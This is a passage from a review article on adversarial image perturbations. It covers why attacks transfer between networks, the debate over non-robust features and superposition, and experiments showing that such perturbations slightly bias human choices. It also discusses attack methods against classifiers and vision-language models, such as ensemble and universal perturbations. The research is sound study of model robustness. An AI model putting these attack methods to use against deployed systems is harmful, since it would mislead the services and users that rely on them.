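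The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights that still work well after small disturbances to them, reduced the share of bugs at one level from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at about 3.3 levels, whereas robust training raised it to about 13.

The measure assumes that a mistake made by all the copies reflects use of a data feature. Because the copies share a design and a set of training photographs, it would miss any flaw that the photographs produce in every copy. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for some designs and image collections, and think that bugs and features lie on a continuum. They checked the link with learning by repeating Nakkiran's experiment. Training on non-transferring pictures gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets and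 7.8% with fixed ones, far below their results for standard attacks. Despite its limit, the measure is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a perturbation contains something predictive.

### Features that depend on the training method

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises the strongest doubt about whether non-robust features matter beyond the networks that learned them. It compared training methods and found that these features were much less useful to networks trained without labels. The drop was large on CIFAR-10 and steeper on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. Non-robust features gave 65% of normal performance when networks trained with labels, 14% when they learned by removing noise, and 7% when they learned by matching different views of the same picture. The corresponding figures for robust features were 88%, 86% and 78%.

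The researchers also made non-robust pictures from networks trained without labels, whose features did not carry over to other methods either. Even within one network, an attack on the matching objective had little effect on the classification objective, and vice versa. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, like a meaningless mark that someone has planted in the training pictures to signal a category.

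The comparison with a planted mark goes too far. A feature is useful, by definition, if it predicts the label in ordinary photographs, and a pattern can do that even if nothing in training without labels favors learning it. The 2023 results show that two systems trained on the same photographs may learn different brittle patterns, but they don't show that non-robust features are bugs.

More recent work on transfer supports the same conclusion. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer was strongly associated with shared pretraining, the general training a network receives before developers adapt it to a task. Some attacks depended more on shared architecture and others on shared pretraining and data, so the similarities an attacker finds between two systems depend partly on the method of attack.

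### The argument from superposition

Superposition is the name for the overlapping storage of features that Gorton and Lewis blame for adversarial errors. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, and when there are more features than dimensions the directions cannot all be at right angles. The reading for feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i,

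where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between the two directions. Suppose that 200 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as a fully active cat feature would. Ordinary photographs rarely cause this because they activate few features at once, and the small overlaps do not line up.

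Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Robust training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced superposition. Ordinary networks had about twice as much overlap between features as robust ones. They also estimated which features were active in an image classifier, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into a few components at a time. A strong attack raised the number of active components in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits an attack that works through many small overlaps, although other disruptions could also activate extra components.

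Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They invented a task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them recalculate the correct answer after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. When the network had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes, the representations overlapped, and the attacks closely followed the directions predicted from those overlaps. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

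The same study gives a different explanation of transfer. Networks can share a weakness because similar data have led them to store features in similar ways. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to occur together in a regular pattern, separately trained networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Perturbations did not have to change the correct answer to transfer at that rate.

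Evidence from real classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared how an attack was predicted to affect the other classes with how it actually affected them. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Superposition may matter more for ImageNet, where a common network has 512 dimensions for 1,000 classes. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

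In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues find the wider case unresolved. They point to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which counted features differently and found that the count can rise as a network becomes more robust. The count should fall if Gorton and Lewis are right that robustness comes from storing fewer features. Neither side can observe an image classifier's features directly, so the disagreement may come from their estimation methods.

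### Transfer usually goes with predictive features

Despite these complications, the experiments agree that perturbations which transfer well between image classifiers tend to contain patterns from which a new network can learn to classify real photographs. The network learns almost nothing from perturbations that hardly transfer. This relation held across the five designs that Ilyas and colleagues compared, for Nakkiran's deliberately isolated perturbations, and in the 2026 replication.

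Robust networks use different patterns from ordinary ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that targeted perturbations from an ordinary network barely transferred, but those from a slightly robust network transferred far better. Transfer was best from networks trained against a total change of only 1/16, which is about 0.3 levels if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture. For untargeted attacks, transfer to ordinary networks declined as the source network's robust training became stronger.

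This may help explain two findings that seem to conflict. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations from robust networks transfer more widely, and attributed this to the meaningful features that such networks share. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that attacks generated from robust networks work poorly on ordinary ones. A mildly robust network still uses many of the patterns that ordinary networks use, while a strongly robust one may ignore them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) fits this reading, because it found that attacks transferred well among robust classifiers, even of different designs, but weakly outside that group.

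The link is a tendency, and the superposition experiments show that networks can in principle share a weakness without sharing a useful pattern. Still, Nakkiran obtained bugs by requiring other networks to keep the original label, whereas an ensemble attack requires networks to change it. The ensemble perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues showed to people are therefore unlikely to be bugs of this kind, although they could still exploit a flaw common to many networks.

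## Damage or direction: experiments on what moves people

An adversarial perturbation can lead someone to call a cat a dog by damaging the original picture or by biasing them towards the target class, dog. The two main human studies, by Elsayed and colleagues and by Veerabadran and colleagues, used several designs to distinguish these effects.

### How a faint signal can affect a choice

In the later study, people had to say which of two almost identical pictures looked more like a cat. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, yet their choices were not random. Elsayed and Mozer add that many earlier experiments have found people using visual signals too weak to notice.

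A simple model of decisions shows how this can happen. Suppose that a viewer adds up the evidence in a picture, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs the total. Let e be the evidence for the original class and s the evidence that the perturbation adds for the target class. The viewer chooses the target when s − e plus the noise is above zero, so

P(target) = Φ(s − e),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

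A faint feature with s = 0.1, a tenth of the size of the noise, raises choices of the target from 50% to 54% if the picture gives no other reason to prefer either answer (e = 0). If the picture also contains evidence of 2 for the original class, the feature raises errors only from 2.3% to 2.9%. The table adds an intermediate case and compares the feature with damage that removes 0.1 of the evidence for the original class.

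| Evidence for the original class | Target choices without a perturbation | With 0.1 added for the target | With 0.1 removed from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original class not an option) | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 1 (a brief glimpse) | 15.9% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 2 (a longer look) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Showing a picture only briefly makes a faint signal easier to detect because it weakens the competing evidence. But brief display can't reveal whether the perturbation added a feature or damaged the picture, since the last two columns are identical whenever the original class is one of the options. Telling these apart requires a task in which the visible content favours neither answer.

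### Brief glimpses with a right answer

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people, who each completed between 140 and 950 trials. Every session used one of three category pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes (the "hazard" group), or broccoli and cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, then replaced it for 20 milliseconds each to cut short the brain's processing of the picture. The viewer then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons.

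The short exposure kept people from answering perfectly even on unaltered pictures. It also left little time for later stages of the visual system to send signals back to earlier ones. The networks had no such feedback, so the researchers expected hurried viewers to process pictures more like the networks did.

They also adapted the networks to human eyesight. Before a picture reached any of the ten networks in the ensemble, a simulated retina blurred it more towards the edges, based on measurements from macaque monkeys. This stopped the attack from relying on fine detail that a person looking at the centre of the screen could not see. In the later study, Veerabadran and colleagues did not find a reliably strong benefit from this blurring.

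The main comparison used three versions of each photograph: the unaltered original, a version with a perturbation of 32 levels that pushed it towards the other category in the pair, and a mirrored control with the same perturbation turned upside down. The researchers kept only perturbations that had fooled all ten networks.

The table shows how many people were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on each of the other versions. The last column gives the p-value for the comparison with mirrored perturbations across all trials, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the alignment had no effect.

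| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than on mirrored perturbations | p-value, perturbed against mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | below 0.001 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | below 0.001 |

The result for spiders and snakes is borderline, and that group was the smallest. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed these data as their Experiment 1 and estimated that errors rose overall by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with mirrored perturbations. That analysis treated the 91 combinations of person and pair as separate results, although they came from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

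The mirrored perturbations may also have done some harm. For cats and dogs, 29 people did worse on the perturbed pictures than on unaltered ones, but only 22 did worse on them than on those with mirrored perturbations. The vegetable pictures show no such gap. General damage therefore seems to have contributed to the worse performance, but alignment mattered as well.

Alignment alone does not show that the target class mattered, because the aligned perturbation may hide more telling details than its mirror image does. Veerabadran and colleagues took this possibility seriously because of a follow-up in which 50 people sorted pictures of cats and dogs with no time limit. The participants misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

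A person with unlimited time can examine all the remaining detail, so extra errors may mean that the perturbation hid something useful. In the decision model, the two error rates are 0.24 units of evidence apart. We can't tell from the error rates alone whether the perturbation removed that much evidence for the original class, added that much for the target, or did some of each.

### When both answers are wrong

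Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by also running trials in which both options were wrong, as with the airplane that people had to call a cat or a dog. The perturbation in these pictures was slightly larger, at 40 levels. Each target came up equally often, so someone who always pressed "dog" would match the target half the time, as would someone who guessed.

People chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups. Damage alone would have left the rate at half.

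The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, followed by cats and dogs, then vegetables. Oddly, this first group had the weakest result in the comparison with mirrored perturbations. The decision model suggests one reason. Spiders and snakes have very different shapes, so even a glimpse may provide a lot of evidence for the right answer, which would hide a modest pull towards the wrong one. That evidence is absent when the picture shows neither animal. This is only a guess, and the larger perturbation could also have contributed.

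The vegetable perturbations were also the least effective on networks outside the ensemble. They misled the two test networks on 57% and 74% of pictures, compared with 85–89% for the other two groups. Three groups are too few to establish a relationship, but it makes sense that perturbations that transfer poorly to other networks would also influence people less.

Response times give some further support. When neither answer was right, people responded fastest in the hazard group and slowest in the vegetable group, so faster responses went with a stronger pull towards the target. Elsayed and colleagues report a perfect negative correlation between response time and pull, but it rests on only three group averages. More usefully, they also split the trials by speed and found a significant pull among quick responses but not slow ones.

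Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly because the perturbation had made them more confident. Alternatively, the slow responses may include many trials on which the viewer saw very little and eventually guessed. Either way, the perturbation's effect on choices does not seem to come from people deliberating over an unanswerable question and settling on a strategy.

When the right answer was available, people responded more slowly on average to perturbed pictures than to unaltered or mirrored ones, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that evidence for the target competed with evidence for the original class. That is plausible, but damage would also slow people down, so the result does little to distinguish between the explanations.

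In the talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) describes two limitations of the early study. The perturbations were much larger than those needed to fool networks, and the effect on people had appeared only with very brief viewing. In one example, a picture of a spider was perturbed towards "snake", and about 70% of hurried viewers called it a snake. Elsayed says that anyone who takes a proper look will call it a spider. The 70% comes from only six people, so it illustrates the effect but is not a reliable estimate of its size.

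### Comparing two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to detect the influence of smaller perturbations on people who could look for as long as they liked. In their Experiments 2–4, the two pictures shown side by side were of the same scene, which set e to zero in the decision model without a brief exposure.

The perturbations came from an ensemble of six networks, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Because participants worked online, the researchers could not control their screens or viewing distance, so they optimised each perturbation to keep working when the whole picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk by up to half, or moved by up to a quarter of its width. This may favour coarser patterns, which people are more likely to pick up, so the results may not apply to every attack with the same budget.

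Each person answered 104 questions, including eight with an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered picture of a cat or of a dog looked more like a cat. Answering one of these incorrectly ended the session in Experiments 2 and 3, and answering two incorrectly ended it in Experiment 4. The table describes the pairs using "cat" as the category people were asked about. The fifth column gives the average preference, in percentage points above 50%, for the picture the networks rated more cat-like.

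| Experiment | First picture | Second picture | People | Preference above 50% (95% interval) | Cohen's d at 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, perturbed to be more cat-like | The same cat, perturbed to be less cat-like | 389 | 3–5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object with the perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5–7 points | 0.20 |
| 4 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5–7 points | 0.18 |

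Cohen's d divides the average preference by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small, and here it means that the average preference was a fifth of that spread. Over all four budgets, the effects were larger. Partial eta squared, which compares the size of an effect with the unexplained variation, was between 0.25 and 0.29.

Each experiment used four categories or pairs of categories, and people leaned in the predicted direction in all twelve cases. The lean grew with the budget but also varied by category, so no single figure describes how strongly a given budget affects people.

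Experiment 2 uses the most natural question, since people can sensibly judge which of two cat pictures is more cat-like. But the perturbation that made the networks more confident may simply have sharpened the photograph, while the other one blurred it. A sharper picture of a cat is likely to look more cat-like even without new cat features, so this difference in sharpness could explain people's choices.

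Experiment 3 removes that problem by starting with a picture of something other than a cat and adding the same perturbation to both copies, mirrored in one of them. Mirroring left to right is also a stricter control than the upside-down version from 2018, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than its top and bottom. But a pattern that lines up with edges in the picture may be more noticeable than its mirror image, so people might have chosen the picture that looked stranger to them because they had no better reason to choose either.

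Experiment 4 avoids this by using the same pair of pictures for two opposite questions. In some blocks of trials people had to choose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Suppose the cat perturbation distorted its picture more visibly, and people picked that picture 60% of the time whatever the question. They would agree with the networks on 60% of the cat questions and 40% of the truck questions, for an average of 50%. The actual average was reliably higher, so people's choices depended on the category they were asked about.

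The weakness of Experiment 4 is that it asked a strange question. When neither picture looks anything like a cat or a truck, people may disagree about what they are supposed to judge. The researchers had also told participants that their answers would be compared with a machine's. An odd question that people interpret differently would normally add noise and weaken an effect, but it also makes it harder to tell what kind of judgement people were making.

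### Checks on distortion and salience

The distortion problem in Experiment 3 was real. In a control experiment, three groups of 50 people saw the pairs perturbed towards "cat" with a budget of 16 levels, and each group answered a different question. *Comparing human and machine visual perception* (Veerabadran, 2024) describes this experiment in detail.

| Question | Preference for the perturbed picture over the mirrored version, relative to 50% (95% interval) |
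|---|---|
| Which is more cat-like? | 10 to 18 points above |
| Which is more distorted? | 9 to 17 points above |
| Which is more truck-like? | 2 points below to 4 points above |

The aligned perturbation made pictures look more distorted, by enough to account for the whole preference in the cat question. But if people had simply been choosing the more distorted picture, they should have done so in the truck question too, and their answers to that question were indistinguishable from guesses.

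This control is convincing evidence against a general habit of choosing the odder picture. It is less decisive against the possibility that the distortion happens to resemble a category and so acts as a crude cue to it. For example, a roughened surface might suggest fur and make a picture look more like a cat but not more like a truck.

The same possibility applies to Experiment 4, because all four of its pairs combine an animal with a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. Reversing the question rules out a fixed preference for one picture, but people could still be broadly associating roughness with animals and clean edges with objects. They would then be responding to the direction of the attack, but only in a very general way.

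An early version of the comparison task gives some reason to take this seriously. When one picture was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "dog", Elsayed found only slight and unreliable agreement between people and networks, and suggested that the two animals share too many features for people to tell the perturbations apart. However, in the 2018 experiment, perturbations did influence people's choices between cat and dog, and between other similar categories, when neither answer was right. That experiment used perturbations of 40 levels and very brief exposures, so finer distinctions may need a larger perturbation or weaker competing evidence.

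Veerabadran and colleagues also tested several other simple explanations. The average result in Experiment 4 did not seem to come from a few unusual pictures, because the effects of individual pictures were approximately normally distributed in almost every condition. The researchers also measured how much each perturbation changed the visible structure of its photograph, and found no good evidence that people were more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture added to a plain sky. When they shuffled the data, all the effects disappeared.

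In a separate task, people named the category of single pictures. They made relatively few errors even at 16 levels, so the perturbations had not obviously turned the photographs into pictures of something else.

Another result fits more directly with the idea that a perturbation's direction influences people. Across picture pairs in Experiments 2, 3 and 4, human preferences correlated with the responses of a network not used to make the perturbations. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18, where 1 would mean that the pairs ranked in the same order for both. So pictures that affected this network more also tended to affect people more, although the network's responses predicted only a small part of the variation in human choices.

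*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) also steered people towards particular answers, using networks to generate images of digits intended to make people choose one digit over another. People chose the intended digit almost 60% of the time for the two most effective networks, about 30% for two others and 20% for the least effective one. Because the images were newly generated, they may contain visible parts of the intended digit. The results show that generated images can influence which answer people choose, but they are not evidence about small changes to photographs.

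### How small the effect is

At the smallest budget in Experiment 4, people made the choice that the networks predicted on 52% of trials, while a network outside the ensemble did so on 85.3%. Someone who answered 100 of these questions would agree with the networks 52 times on average, but chance would typically move that score up or down by about five. Researchers therefore can't detect the effect in one person's answers and have to combine thousands of answers to see it.

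In the decision model, a rate of 52% corresponds to a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and 85.3% to about 1.05. Relative to the variation in their choices, the perturbation moved the network around twenty times as far as it moved people. The comparison is rough because much of the variation in human choices comes from noise within each viewer, whereas a network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time.

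Inattention explains little of the gap. Inattentive people guess, which pulls the average towards 50%, but even if people had guessed on half the trials, their rate on the other half would have been only 54%. Guessing alone would lower the rate from 85.3% to 52% only if people guessed on about 94% of trials, and people that inattentive would probably have failed the obvious questions.

Veerabadran and colleagues instead point to deeper differences between people and networks. People learn from much richer visual experience, use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, and represent the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The human visual system also has extensive feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack. Other researchers have found that networks with some of these properties are more robust, but the human experiments did not test which properties protect people.

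In the model, even a genuine feature of the target class has little influence if it is faint compared with the noise, so the small size of the effect does not by itself favour the damage explanation. A bias of 2 percentage points also does not mean that 2% of people saw a cat, because everyone might have shifted very slightly, or a few people or pictures might have accounted for more of the change.

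### Which explanations survive

Damage alone cannot explain why people favour the attacker's target when both options are wrong, or why they reverse their preference when the question changes from cats to trucks. It probably still adds to errors in tasks where the original class is one of the options.

Selective damage to an image is closer to feature injection than to mere degradation, because its effect depends on the target class. A perturbation aimed at "sheep" might erase straight lines from a photograph, for instance, leaving it softer and slightly more sheep-like than the version aimed at "chair". A defender of the damage explanation could argue that this is still harm, but removing evidence against sheep has the same effect on a choice between the two pictures as adding evidence for sheep.

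Feature injection fits the main findings. Faint fur or part of an ear would bias people's choices towards the target, more strongly as the perturbation budget grew, and would explain why the question people were asked mattered. Feature injection also fits the sensitivity to mirroring if the perturbation works partly by reshaping edges or textures already in the photograph. The experiments do not show whether the mirrored perturbations still biased choices towards the target.

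Shared sensitivity to image statistics would produce the same pattern of choices. Veerabadran and colleagues prefer this explanation, partly because of a version of Experiment 4 that compared two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across a picture, somewhat as early stages of the visual system do. Self-attention networks are less like the visual system because they can relate distant parts of a picture directly. People chose the predicted picture on 51.5% of trials with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with perturbations from self-attention networks. Both rates were reliably above chance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

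If the effect depended on a close resemblance between network architecture and the brain, the convolutional networks should have had the advantage. They did not, which suggests that the common factor lies in the images. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether people were using statistics that nobody could name or faint but recognisable features.

People and networks may also share a flaw. Small local filters are a less likely source of it, because perturbations from self-attention networks, which don't rely on such filters, worked on people at least as well. But both kinds of network learned from the same photographs, and natural images could have taught people and networks the same misleading shortcut. Neither study tested whether the patterns help predict the category in ordinary photographs, so neither can show whether people and networks share a flaw or a sensitivity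 to useful statistical patterns.

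## What the perturbations contain: edges, texture and object parts

If perturbations sway people by adding features such as faint fur or part of an ear, those features should be detectable. Researchers have looked for them by inspecting altered pictures, measuring properties of the perturbations, and asking people to identify amplified perturbations shown without the original pictures. Much of the evidence still rests on the researchers' impressions, and most of the measurements concern neural networks rather than people.

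### What the altered pictures look like

Elsayed and colleagues noticed four kinds of change in the pictures from their brief-viewing experiment. Some perturbations broke up the edges of objects, mainly with medium-sized ripples at right angles to the edge. Others strengthened edges, either by raising the contrast or by creating a boundary between two textures. Some altered the texture of a surface, and some altered dark regions, where a small change can be easier to see. The researchers called these observations informal and said they had not designed controlled experiments to show how the pictures worked.

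The listed changes fit several explanations. Broken edges damage the original image. New texture could be added fur or scales, while a stronger edge could outline a new part or just sharpen an existing outline. Dark regions make a perturbation more visible, whatever it contains. Nobody counted how often each change occurred or compared the counts with people's errors.

The researchers had expected category features partly because of earlier attacks that had to work from many viewpoints. These included the cat with computer-like parts and a patch that looks somewhat like a toaster, designed to make networks label images "toaster". A pattern that works from many viewpoints cannot depend on the exact position of each pixel, so it would plausibly be coarser and more meaningful. But the patch is a conspicuous object, so it is weak evidence about faint perturbations.

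Elsayed and colleagues also varied their method on one photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. To them, the cat looked more dog-like even with a budget of only 8 levels. The resemblance weakened when they removed the simulated retina or attacked fewer networks. They picked this photograph because it made subtle effects easy to see, and did not use it in the experiment.

### Measuring edges

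Veerabadran and colleagues related one measured property of their perturbations to people's choices. In their Experiment 5, 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph, both perturbed towards the same category (cat, dog, bird or bottle) with a budget of 16 levels, and had to choose the one that looked more like that category. One perturbation came from two convolutional networks and the other from two self-attention networks. All four networks were trained on the same images, and the two pairs had similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

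Participants chose the self-attention version on about 60–63% of trials, a large effect by the usual convention (Cohen's d = 0.91). The researchers found no good evidence that the two sets of pictures differed in brightness or contrast.

By eye, the self-attention perturbations seemed to have more structure, which followed the edges of the photographs. To check part of this impression, the researchers smoothed each perturbation with a filter that reduces noise but keeps strong edges, then ran a standard edge detector and counted the short edge elements it found. The self-attention perturbations contained more of them (d = 0.68). People also tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had more edges, but the rank correlation was only 0.16 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25). Squared, that means the difference in edges accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in how the pairs rank.

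This measure counts edges within the perturbation. It doesn't depend on whether those edges line up with edges in the photograph or look like part of a cat, so the outline of an ear and a meaningless grid could get the same score.

The networks also differed in shape bias, which is how often a network classifies an object by its shape when its texture matches a different object. The self-attention model had a shape bias of 46.9%, and the convolutional model 41.7%. Because human vision relies heavily on shape, Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention networks represent images more as humans do. That is plausible, but the networks differ in many other ways, and a five-point gap cannot show that shape caused the preference.

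It is also unclear how much of the preference in Experiment 5 had to do with the target category. In the decision model, that preference corresponds to a shift of about 0.29, but when the researchers tested each kind of network separately, the shifts were only about 0.04 for convolutional perturbations and 0.06 for self-attention ones. If the self-attention perturbations carried that much more evidence than the convolutional ones, and only for their own target category, people should have chosen the predicted picture on about 63% of trials in the separate test, but they chose it on 52.5%.

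Most of the preference may therefore come from something self-attention perturbations share, whatever their target. Clearer edges, for instance, might make a picture seem to contain more of any object. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and the categories and budgets may have too. As a control, it would help to ask people which of two cat-perturbed pictures looks more like a truck. If they still preferred the self-attention version, the preference would be largely independent of the target.

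### Higher-order statistics and category features

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond alike because both are sensitive to subtle "higher-order statistics" of natural images. Low-order statistics describe pixels singly or in pairs. They include average brightness, contrast, and how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be. Higher-order statistics describe how larger groups of pixels vary together. They can capture edges, for example, because an edge requires many pixels to change from dark to light along the same line. Scrambling a photograph can remove its edges while preserving the correlations between pairs of pixels.

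An ear or a patch of fur is also a higher-order pattern by this definition, so feature injection is a special case of the statistical account. The statistical account also allows for patterns that push the visual system towards "cat" but that nobody could name, however strong the perturbation.

The results on edges fit both accounts. A more direct approach is to extract the perturbation and ask people what they see in it.

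### Bringing out hidden content

A perturbation from a single network usually looks like noise even when amplified. Menn and colleagues suspected that recognisable content was there but hidden, because each network's gradient is noisy and each network has learned only some of the features that identify an object. Averaging over networks should help with both problems. Noise that differs between networks cancels, while the fragments that they have learned combine into a fuller shape. For each photograph x, they computed

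V(x) = average of Vᵢ(x + noiseᵢⱼ), over networks i = 1 to 270 and noisy copies j = 1 to 10,

where Vᵢ is the perturbation computed on network i. If the noise in all 2,700 perturbations were independent, averaging would reduce it by a factor of √2,700, or about 52. If the ten perturbations from each network shared all their noise, the factor would be √270, or about 16.

People identified 80.7% of the averaged perturbations in a test that covered 200 perturbations in four sets, with twelve people judging each set. Menn and colleagues did not run a full human test on single-network perturbations. Instead, they tested both kinds on a network that had played no part in the averaging. It chose the right category for 56% of the averaged perturbations and 5.5% of the single-network ones, compared with 5% for guessing. The shapes were fainter but still visible without the noisy copies. They also appeared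 in attacks that search by trial and error instead of following a gradient.

Because these attacks were untargeted, the hidden shape was a negative of the object already in the photograph. The researchers reversed this negative before showing it to people. Adding a faint negative of a shark to a picture of a shark lowers the shark's contrast, which degrades the image but gives people no reason to see the shark as something else in particular.

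Menn and colleagues give examples of targeted attacks, judged by eye. Besides the Siamese cat that became more like a tiger, they show a hen pushed towards "cock", which gained a larger, redder comb and more colourful feathers. They deliberately chose closely related categories, because networks differ in how they change an image between very different ones, such as a car and a snake, and the features then tend to cancel when averaged. The human experiments often used equally different pairs, such as an omelet and a cat, so these examples may not represent what their participants saw.

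### Does the recognisable part explain the attack?

Menn and colleagues also tested whether the recognisable content was responsible for fooling networks. They used hand-drawn outlines to divide each averaged perturbation into the part over the object and the part over the background. They then added one part at a time to the photograph, changing each affected pixel value by about 5 levels. The ranges below cover three attack methods.

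| Added to the photograph | Average accuracy of test networks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% |
| Random noise of the same size | 82.0% |
| Perturbation from a single network | 63.3–77.0% |
| Averaged perturbation, whole picture | 13.2–19.7% |
| Averaged perturbation, object only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Averaged perturbation, background only | 60.6–69.0% |

The single-network row leaves out the network that was attacked, so it measures transfer. Averaging made the perturbations much more effective, which suggests that averaging kept what networks have in common. The part over the object caused most of the drop in accuracy, even though the objects covered only about 45% of the picture area. The difference remained with larger changes. In a version without the noisy copies, changes of about 25 levels over the object cut accuracy to 11.3%, while accuracy with background changes never fell below about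 61%.

This does not quite show that recognisable shapes fooled the networks. The researchers treated everything inside the object's outline as recognisable, including any noise. Networks also rely heavily on the object itself, so an unrecognisable perturbation inside the outline might do more harm than one in the background. The attack also used only the sign of each change, which made faint noise as strong as a clear outline. People had judged a version that kept the differences in strength, so the pattern they saw was not quite the one the researchers added to the photographs.

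The background part of the perturbation still lowered the networks' accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points, so the object region does not account for the attack's whole effect. Menn and colleagues do not rule out other causes.

### Patterns that work on many pictures or models

Making a single perturbation work on many photographs can also bring out shared content, because details specific to any one photograph drop out. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations to make networks assign an entire category, such as ostriches, to a chosen target class. With a budget of 15 levels, these succeeded on 71–86% of new pictures, depending on the network. When the researchers removed the budget and required success on every test picture, the perturbations developed repeated patterns that looked like features of the target.

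Akhtar and colleagues found that these patterns became more pronounced when the original and target classes looked less alike. Menn and colleagues instead had difficulty with dissimilar classes, perhaps because they averaged over many networks while Akhtar and colleagues attacked one network at a time.

The clearest patterns came from a further procedure that repeatedly selected and amplified the regions that the network's deeper layers responded to most. Other networks also gave these patterns the intended label, so they were not specific to one network. But the researchers judged the resemblance by eye, and these patterns were made without a perturbation budget or with selective amplification, unlike the perturbations in the human choice experiments.

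*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports similar impressions from networks that process each picture at several resolutions at once. In one example, an attack added shading that made a blurry ray look like a mouse, and the network's answer moved towards "shrew".

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with such impressions. The researchers studied CLIP, a type of network that learns to match pictures with captions, and computed perturbations that disrupt its answers whatever picture they are added to. Although the attacks were not aimed at any particular wrong answer, many of the perturbations looked like buildings mixed with fragments of text. As the researchers drew on more networks, the shapes became clearer and the attacks more effective. The average success rate in classification rose from 48% with one network to 69% with a pool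 of 16 and 76% with a pool of 64.

However, CLIP networks associated these building-like patterns with unrelated things, such as cheese. A shape that people recognise in a perturbation is therefore not necessarily what the network responds to. It may be a by-product of the training images, since networks trained on aerial and satellite images produced perturbations that looked like such images. According to Huang and colleagues, though, what people see in targeted perturbations generally matches the target.

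Several studies of targeted attacks link such content to transfer. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that perturbations which failed to transfer to the commercial models of the time were nearly uniform and had little clear detail. Perturbations that carried local detail from a picture of the target transferred much better. A method that matched the target picture as a whole achieved the closest match according to the attacked networks, but it transferred worst.

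In an example from *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), adding more sea lion features to a perturbation raised the probability a network assigned to "sea lion". *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that perturbations that transfer to newer models also reflect the target's content, but bases this on three pairs of pictures examined by eye.

People may not notice perturbations of this kind. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people sorted 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 42% of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8. Visibility can also vary widely between attacks with the same budget. In a second test, with all perturbations at 16 levels, people picked out 84% of those made by one attack and only about 30% of those made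 by two others. Neither test recorded what people thought the perturbations depicted or measured any effect on their choice of category.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have removed the recognisable content from a perturbation, kept the rest and measured people's choices again. Researchers would need to do this to find out whether that content is what influences people.

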